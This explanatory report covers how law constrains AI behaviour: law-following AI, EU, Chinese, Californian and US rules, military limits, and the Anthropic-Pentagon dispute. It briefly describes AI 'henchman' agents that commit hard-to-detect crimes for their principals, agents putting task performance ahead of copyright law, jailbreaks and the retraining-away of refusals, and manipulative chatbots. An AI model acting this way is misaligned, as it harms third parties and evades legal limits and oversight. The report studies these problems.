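# Specifying and enforcing legally required behaviour in AI systems

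## What does it mean for a law to constrain how an AI system behaves?

A behavioural constraint on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule about what the system may, must or must not do. A few such rules are already law. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the European Union have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Other constraints, at various stages between proposal and law, would require a system to refuse an illegal order from its operator, comply with a treaty, or get human approval before using lethal force. The subject concerns engineers as much as lawyers, because a constraint can be legally valid and still have no effect on how the system behaves.

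Laws ordinarily direct what people do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) observes that even when the law regulates a company or a government, it does so through the humans who act for it. AI agents fit this arrangement badly. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as using software tools, with little supervision. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who gives the early work of a start-up to a team of agents. One scrapes websites for market research, perhaps against the sites' terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas that may belong to somebody else, and a third writes revenue forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. None of these agents is a legal person, so nobody can sue one, but in practice each either follows or breaks the law, which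 is why Kolt calls them "de facto subjects of law".

### Three kinds of rule

Much of the law that touches AI does not regulate how AI systems behave. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 sanction for a brief that relied on fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The court applied a rule about lawyers, which would also have applied if a trainee had invented the cases. The judgment did not require any change to how ChatGPT works.

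Other rules govern the procedures of whoever builds the model (the developer). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of large models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The statute does refer to the risk of a model doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*). But the duty to publish a framework concerns documents, and a developer can publish an excellent framework and still release a model that extorts people.

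The EU's ban on "nudification" constrains how an AI system behaves because whether a company is fined depends on what its software produces. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Formally, the law still regulates what people do with these systems. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system, and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

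The line between regulating procedure and regulating behaviour is not always clear. Under the political deal of May 2026, summarised in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban covers systems that a company markets to make such images or markets without reasonable safety measures against them. A duty to take reasonable safety measures governs the company's procedure at least as much as the system's behaviour.

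A legislature does not need to write a new rule for every AI behaviour it wants to regulate. Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to follow existing law as if they were human actors, whether or not that law applies to them. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and would change the law so that it does apply, treating AI agents as "legal actors" that can act and owe duties but need not have any rights. The difference matters less to engineers, because under either approach someone has to build a system that does what the law requires.

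### Model, system and deployment

The model is the trained part of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output. A system is what a company builds around a model so that people can use it, with standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and connections to tools such as a web browser. Deployment is the operation of the system in a particular place, for specific users and under that country's law. The deployer is whoever puts the system to use or offers it to others, often a different company from the developer.

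A constraint can apply at any of these levels. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or leave the model alone and change the system. The safeguards that Kitson (2026) lists for the nudification ban in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, safe prompt design and abuse detection, mostly work at the system level. So do the output filters that Kolt and colleagues describe, which sort a model's answers into hazard categories with a legal origin, such as defamation or violent crime. Some constraints make sense only at deployment. The nudification ban, for example, depends on consent, so two identical images can differ in legality because only one subject agreed. Inspecting the model cannot reveal who consented, so the deployer has to get that information from outside the model.

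O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that an evaluation may measure a model alone, a model inside a larger system, or a human who has access to either. A good result for one is weak evidence about the others. A system's filters may catch nearly everything a model with bad tendencies gets wrong, but they offer no protection when the model is used outside that system. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public, anyone can run it without the original filters, and anyone with modest skill can also retrain it to remove its trained refusals.

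Who is responsible under such a law depends on which activity it regulates. O'Keefe and colleagues list four activities to which a statute could attach a duty: developing, possessing, deploying and using an AI agent. Their sample provisions vary in severity. A developer might owe reasonable care to ensure that the agent follows the law, while a deployer might be strictly liable if the agent breaks it, meaning liable without any proof of carelessness.

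### Principals, agents and intent alignment

When one party acts on another's behalf, lawyers and economists call the person or body giving the instructions the principal and whoever carries them out the agent. Under American agency law, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it, a human agent must generally obey the principal, but only when the instructions are lawful. A contract to do something unlawful is unenforceable, and an agent who commits a wrong on the principal's orders is still personally liable. Legal liability can therefore deter both of them, and a principal who wants a crime committed must find an agent willing to share the risk.

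An AI agent has no such stake, and whether it obeys the law depends on how its developers built it. Most alignment research aims at intent alignment, which means reliably acting as the principal intends, whether or not the intention is lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why an intent-aligned system might not obey the law.

One reason is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee intent alignment. Current training methods fail often enough that a principal who wants an agent to stay within the law may get one that does not. The other reason would apply even if that technical problem were completely solved. If the principal wants a crime committed, an agent that faithfully does what its principal wants will commit it. O'Keefe and colleagues call this type of agent an "AI henchman". A competent henchman weighs the legal consequences for its principal, so it avoids offences that are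 easy to detect and trace. That leaves offences that are hard to detect, for which punishment after the fact helps least.

An intermediate case, which may turn out to be the most common, is a principal who asks for a website by Friday, says nothing about copyright and would rather not think about it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well AI agents comply with United States copyright law, and reports that the agents tend to put task performance ahead of legal constraints.

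The finding covers one area of law in one country. It does not show whether the agents correctly judged what their users wanted, though that makes little difference to the copyright holder.

Some proposals therefore add limits to intent alignment. Value alignment adds ethical limits, usually chosen by the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, an agent that obeys its principal except where that would break a law in a defined set.

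### Four steps from rule to result

A rule must go through four steps before it constrains an AI system. First, someone chooses the rule. Second, someone turns it into a specification, a statement of the required behaviour precise enough to build to and test against. Third, verification establishes that the system meets the specification, to the satisfaction of someone who does not simply trust the operator. Fourth, enforcement makes the constraint hold, either by preventing a breach or by attaching consequences to it.

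Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, and a rule forbids the agent from making false claims about a product. Choosing the rule takes care, because a shop in Dublin with a server in Virginia and a customer in Osaka has several bodies of consumer law to pick from, and a ban on false claims does not cover true ones that mislead. Specifying the rule is harder. An agent told never to contradict the product database can comply while repeating every error in it, and one told to state only what it can prove cannot tell anyone that a coat is warm. To verify compliance, the shop might put ten thousand test questions to the agent and have an outsider mark the answers. The results show little if real customers ask about other things, if the questions had leaked into the model's training data, or if the supplier swaps the model a week later. Enforcement can fail even when the earlier steps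 succeed. A filter that checks each sentence against the database will miss a false impression created by five accurate sentences together, and a fine depends on a customer who notices, complains and has kept a record of the conversation.

Even this small rule raises a problem found throughout criminal law, which is that guilt can depend on what a person knew. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a person commits an offence by making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, even if they never obtain it, but only if they knew the statement was false or were reckless about it. People dispute whether software can know anything in that sense. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that for many purposes the law need not settle the question. Under their proposal, a machine would commit the offence if it made the false statement in a situation where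 a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. They call this "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime. This makes the rule easier to test from outside, but it also makes the specification depend on what a "reasonable person" would expect, a standard courts have argued about for a very long time.

Somebody also has to decide how much failure to tolerate. Kolt and colleagues distinguish probabilistic specifications, which allow a system to err at a stated rate, from formal guarantees. A formal guarantee against false claims seems unachievable for an agent that talks to customers in ordinary language, so the practical questions are what error rate the law will accept and who sets it.

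Ex ante enforcement, such as approval, testing and design rules, applies before anyone uses a system. Ex post enforcement, such as liability and fines, follows a harm or a breach. Driving has both, since the state licenses drivers in advance and courts award damages after a crash. The American ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which would cover the shop's agent, works largely ex post, through actions that the Federal Trade Commission brings. A single rule can also combine the two. American law sets out in advance that builders must make certain premises accessible to disabled people, and penalises them later if they have not. O'Keefe and colleagues think ex ante rules suit developers better than ordinary users, because developers are few and can absorb the cost. They most want ex ante rules for AI agents in government, where legal immunities often weaken sanctions imposed afterwards.

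### Where the idea came from

Kolt and colleagues trace the idea that machines might have rules of their own to Isaac Asimov's fictional "Three Laws of Robotics" of 1942, and note that Alan Turing compared a learning machine to the United States Constitution in 1950. A more useful precedent is the work of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued at the end of the 1990s that the design of software regulates conduct much as law does. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) used the internet's basic protocols as his example. They moved data without identifying the sender or the content, which made it hard for any government to control who said what. This was a design choice, and programmers could make the network easy to regulate by adding layers that identified people and rated content.

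Later writers have taken from Lessig the method of regulation by design. Its standard physical example is the speed bump, which slows drivers without police or fines. But Lessig's essay was at least as much a warning that if code regulates, whoever writes it is making something like law, and he wanted the public to have a say in it.

The debate over autonomous weapons showed how hard the method would be to apply. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, wrote in 2020 that programmers of such weapons would have to encode all the applicable rules of the law of armed conflict, because no human would intervene between the system's decision and its execution. Much of the scholarship of that period also assumed that a legal rule must be turned into computer code before a machine can follow it. Law is hard to encode because so much of it depends on words like "reasonable"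 and "disproportionate".

Large language models weakened the assumption, since they can read a statute in ordinary language and reason about it with some reliability. Cullen O'Keefe set out the idea of law-following AI in 2022, in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The *Fordham* article of 2025 developed it into a legal proposal, and that August more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to critique it. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues devotes considerable space to the weaknesses the scholars found. In 2026 Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors named the wider field legal alignment. It includes the use of legal methods of interpretation as well as the content of legal rules.

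The most recent work, *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), argues that stating the law in a form agents can conform to is not enough, because something must also apply it at the time of each act, as fast as agents act. Standard protocols already let agents connect to tools and communicate with one another. According to the paper, no comparable infrastructure yet exists for attributing an agent's act to someone and allocating liability for it in real time.

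## Which behaviours do governments already require or forbid?

Most civilian rules in force in late 2026 concern what an AI system says or shows to people, and very few concern what an AI agent does with software tools. Four sets of rules cover most of the range: the EU's list of prohibited practices, China's safety standard for generative AI, California's law on companion chatbots, and a political neutrality requirement for the language models that US federal agencies buy. They differ most in how precisely they define compliance. The Chinese standard sets pass marks in percentages, while the EU's ban on manipulation depends on what counts as "significant" harm.

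### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists illegal practices. Eight have been on the list since February 2025, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and harmful manipulation. The bans on "nudification" and on generating child sexual abuse material bring the total to ten.

The manipulation ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be banned, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the system was not intended to distort people's behaviour.

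The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on these prohibitions in 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines count dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices against their interests) as manipulative when they are likely to cause significant harm. If a chatbot gets a lonely man to stay for another hour by telling him it will be sad if he logs off, it is probably using a manipulative technique. Whether this is illegal depends on whether an hour, or a hundred such hours, does him significant harm, which a tester cannot determine from the transcript.

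The nudification ban is closer to something an engineer could build to. Its final text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids a provider (roughly, the company that puts a system on the market) from supplying two kinds of system. The first is a system intended for making intimate images of real people without their consent. The second is a general image generator that makes such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so generating one by accident does not count. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that supplying software "free of charge" in the course of business still counts as placing it on the market.

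To be forbidden under the regulation, an image must realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, which the recitals list, or show that person in sexually explicit activity. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or the brightening of an existing photograph. It apparently also does not cover a realistic picture that puts a woman in a bikini without her agreement, provided the bikini covers every listed part. If a system is meant for intimate images, its safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

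The definition of adequate safeguards is much looser. They must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but no numerical threshold defines sufficient reduction. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies have had to comply since 2 December without final guidelines.

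Open-weight models are the hardest case. Before the regulation was final, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). The regulation partly accommodates this view. It judges whether corrective measures are reasonable according to how the provider released the system, and it requires providers to anticipate only circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Providers must clearly anticipate clever prompts. They may not have to anticipate someone retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals, though this takes only modest skill, and the regulation does not specify whether "significant" refers to the size of the change or the difficulty of making it.

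The argument for regulating the tools is that acting on each image comes too late. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. However, they found manipulated images still online for only eight members. For 22, they found a page that linked to a nudification tool beside the member's biography or portrait, and many of the other cases were traces in search indexes. Even so, the older EU rules depended on victims finding and reporting the material, and the ban does not. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, objects that victims must be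 identifiable to be protected, which she considers a significantly higher threshold.

Britain has dealt with nudification tools through criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on the new offences.

### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures of 2023 govern generative AI services directly, and technical standards support them with more practical requirements (Conventus Law, *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Some of the companies the standard applies to helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

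An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are contrary to "socialist core values", such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, promoting violence and harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), violations of other people's rights (such as defamation), and inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medical information.

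The standard specifies how to test a model for the 31 risks on this list. An assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The assessor decides how to distribute the rest. Human markers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and keyword lists or classifiers check at least 1,000. On both checks, at least 90% of answers must contain none of the 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's unfiltered answers, so a developer cannot pass by adding a strict filter to a bad model.

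A model that refused everything would do very well on that test, so the standard also measures refusals. The assessor writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and tests at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a chatbot that never discusses politics will fail.

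These thresholds are less exact than they look. A model whose true refusal rate on forbidden questions is 93% would still reach 95% on a sample of 300 about one time in ten, by chance. A more serious problem is that the percentage depends on vague judgements, such as whether an answer harms the national image. Assessors must write their own procedures for identifying each risk, so each may be consistent and still disagree with the others.

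The standard's legal force is also limited. The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as "recommended". The 90% pass rate is in the main text, but the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for Reference". CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry. But the standard is meant to support the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register one has good reason to meet the figures.

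### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. The duties fall on the operator, which is whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. The operator is not necessarily the company that trained the model.

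As enacted, the law requires the operator to disclose clearly that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The chatbot may talk to users only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

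It is very easy to check from a log whether a reminder appeared after three hours. The self-harm protocol is far less defined. The law requires the referral and a published description, but it lets the operator choose the detection method and sets no maximum rate of missed cases or false alarms. The operator must decide, without an official question bank, whether a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* should trigger the protocol. The rules for minors also depend on what the operator knows, which gives an operator some reason not to find out. China's standard instead requires a service suitable for children to let guardians limit their use, and any other service to take measures to keep children out.

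### Neutrality in models that US agencies buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in the models' outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the head of the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order.

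Agencies impose the duty on vendors through contracts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and every new contract for a language model must require compliance with the two principles. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. A vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. Vought set no numerical test. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

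Individual agencies have to supply the remaining details. The order forbids developers to encode partisan judgements intentionally. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) also requires that the system "not systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, even unintentionally. Users can still ask for a particular perspective. Contractors must test for bias, using methods such as prompt pairs where feasible. For example, a tester might ask for a short speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare their length, warmth and willingness to argue. The clause does not define how large a difference counts as bias.

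It is also unclear how the two principles fit together, because the clause does not rank them. For example, an accurate answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages a viewpoint. One could reasonably apply neutrality to values and truth-seeking to facts, but people who disagree about politics often disagree about which questions are factual.

| Rule | What the system must do or not do | Who bears the duty | How precise is compliance? |
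| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU manipulation ban | Not distort decisions in ways that cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | Low: depends on effects on people |
| EU nudification ban | Not make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Providers and, for deliberate use, deployers | High for the image, low for adequate safeguards |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Avoid 31 risks; refuse some questions and answer others | Service providers | Numerical: 90% clean answers; refusal rates of at least 95% and at most 5% |
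| California's SB 243 | Disclose that it is AI, refer users at risk to crisis services, remind minors to take breaks | Operators | High for reminders, low for detecting risk |
| US neutrality requirement | Answer truthfully and favour no ideology by default | Vendors, through contracts | Low: documents and tests without a pass mark |

### Five forms of constraint

It helps to sort these rules by form, because the form largely determines how hard a rule is to write down.

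Required outputs are the easiest behaviours to define, at least when the rule fixes both the trigger and the content. Most of the EU's transparency rules do this. Besides requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, the rules require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. A tester can check whether the mark is there. California's crisis referral rule is harder to define because its content is fixed but its trigger is vague.

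A rule against an output works well when someone can recognise that output by looking at it, less well when the output's legality depends on an outside fact such as consent, and badly when it depends on a political judgement. China's list of forbidden outputs includes all three kinds.

None of the four regimes has a detailed rule about what an AI agent may do with its tools, although forbidden actions should in principle be easy to define, since software can record every payment, message or deleted file. The closest is the EU's manipulation ban, which concerns what a system does to people. It defines the forbidden action by its consequences, which a log of the conversation does not record.

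Requirements for human approval are easy to state as a procedure. The AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although the EU has postponed this and other rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. The Department of Energy has a weaker requirement that AI outputs be "advisory only" and not be presented as replacing human judgement in significant government decisions. Meaningful approval is much harder to define, because an official who approves 400 recommendations in an afternoon, too fast to consider each one properly, still satisfies the procedure.

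Limits on what a model may be used for are the hardest to build into the model, because the same output can serve a legal purpose and an illegal one. The EU forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person (quoted in Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). A model that produces a risk score has no information about whether a police officer will consider anything else. The limit makes more sense as a duty on the police force, whose contracts and instructions show what the score is for.

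### How far can a government dictate what a model says?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that schools could not make pupils salute the flag, and in 1974 that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised. A developer can rely on these cases only if a model's output counts as somebody's speech.

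Developers have a reasonable argument that a model's output is their own expression. They choose the training data and write long guidelines about tone and values, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression. The counterargument is that nobody at the company decides on, or even knows about, any particular sentence. Justice Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, raised a similar doubt about platforms that leave such decisions to AI.

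A federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with its companion chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage of the case, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she also held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She allowed product liability claims to go ahead where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it.

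The judge in this case left open whether AI output is speech when she ruled on a motion to dismiss, though the case is sometimes cited as holding that it is not. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Even if a later court decides that developers are not speaking, courts could still strike down a badly drafted mandate for violating users' right to receive information.

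The four kinds of rule would probably fare differently in an American court. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI looks fairly safe, since the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. The EU's ban on child sexual abuse material would be partly vulnerable because it covers wholly synthetic images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography made without real children, though obscene material remains unprotected. EU lawmakers also had to consider free expression, and they defended both new bans as proportionate, partly because the nudification ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people and doesn't apply when the person consents.

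A law requiring every model to be politically neutral would face a serious constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own view of ideological balance. The neutrality order largely avoids this problem because it applies only to what the government buys. A buyer can usually specify a product, but the Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. In practice, it may be hard to keep the order's effects within government purchases. A vendor could give agencies a version with separate instructions, but it might find it cheaper to change the model that everyone uses.

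The case for mandates starts from the fact that companies, mostly a small number of them, already decide what these systems will say. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically enacted law is a more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles without legal authority, and that courts can settle disputes about what the law means. Their argument supports SB 243 and the EU's bans better than it supports the neutrality requirement, which comes from an executive order and a memo, not from a legislature.

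The same methods can be used to enforce political orthodoxy, as China already does. The Chinese standard requires testing for incitement to subvert state power in the same way as for age discrimination, with a question bank and a pass mark. Automation also removes the leeway that human enforcement leaves, because a speech rule built into a model applies to every conversation. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules effects that their drafters never intended.

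American agencies have far less power than the Chinese government over what private chatbots tell the public. But the Energy Department's clause refers to "Government-defined test suites" for bias, so officials can influence what counts as neutral by choosing the test questions. A new administration could change those questions without amending the contract.

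## What limits does the law set on military use of AI?

Most civilian rules on AI do not cover military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American neutrality order exempts national security systems. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once switched on. The general law of armed conflict does limit military AI, as do Pentagon policy and sometimes the terms on which a company sells its model in the United States. In 2026 a dispute over such terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, led to two divergent court rulings.

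### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law applies to any attack, whatever the weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and aim only at the military ones. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This comparison is hard to formalise because the two have no common unit. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be civilian. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail. The United States never ratified it, but accepts that the basic duties bind every state.

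The duties fall on people. The protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the Pentagon's law of war manual takes the position that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. If a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, the legal question is whether the commander who launched it had good reason to rely on it there.

This is why the law mostly governs how armies use a weapon. Suppose a recognition system mistakes one in fifty civilian lorries for a missile launcher. A commander might lawfully use it in a desert where only an enemy convoy is moving, but would probably break the law by using it over a motorway. The software is the same in both places, so testing the software alone cannot establish whether an attack is legal.

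The law sometimes restricts how weapons are designed. It forbids weapons that nobody could aim at a specific military target, and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A few treaties set more specific requirements. In 1907 states agreed not to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A 1996 protocol on landmines sets numerical limits that an engineer could design to. At most 10% of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. But a mine is a simple device that a laboratory can test by the hundred, and states have agreed no comparable limits for software that recognises targets.

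Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews its weapons, as a matter of policy. The duty is a limited check on AI because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and relatively few states are known to have a standing procedure.

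AI also fits the review process badly. A lawyer can examine a missile once, but an update can invisibly change what a recognition system does, and Article 36 does not specify how large a change requires a new review. The article covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which clearly includes an autonomous drone. It is much less clear whether this includes a language model that summarises intelligence and suggests targets, even though an officer may rely heavily on the summary.

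### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often think it does, and it does not ban autonomous weapons.

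The phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. American diplomats said in 2018 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. They said a person can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and against what to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would be useless if a sailor had to confirm each target, so the sailor exercises judgement in switching the gun on and monitoring it.

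The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, which must include a clear way to switch it off. The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

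Some weapons don't need this senior review, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Congress included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI lists it among the act's notable AI provisions.

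The directive's strongest constraints on behaviour are those on time, area and the off switch, because testers can measure them. Its central standard, "appropriate" human judgement, is much weaker because two officials could both read the text correctly and still disagree about whether the same drone meets it. The directive is also departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

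### Nuclear weapons

Congress has legislated on AI in the use of nuclear weapons, but in weaker terms than many summaries suggest. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act also mentions validating communications from those in command, so the policy covers more than the final launch. The act attaches no penalty to a breach of this policy.

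At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance.

A human-control rule is easier to accept for nuclear weapons than for air defence, because a president's decision is a single, identifiable event. The harder problem arises before that decision, if an AI system selects which radar tracks reach the president's advisers. A human would still give the order, but would base it on an account of events that software had assembled in a few minutes.

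### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and largely undisputed history of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

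Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these written limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. At first the terms caused no trouble. With them in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

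In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would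 designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage what they sell. Or he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

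Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The formal designations followed in early March.

### Two designations and two courts

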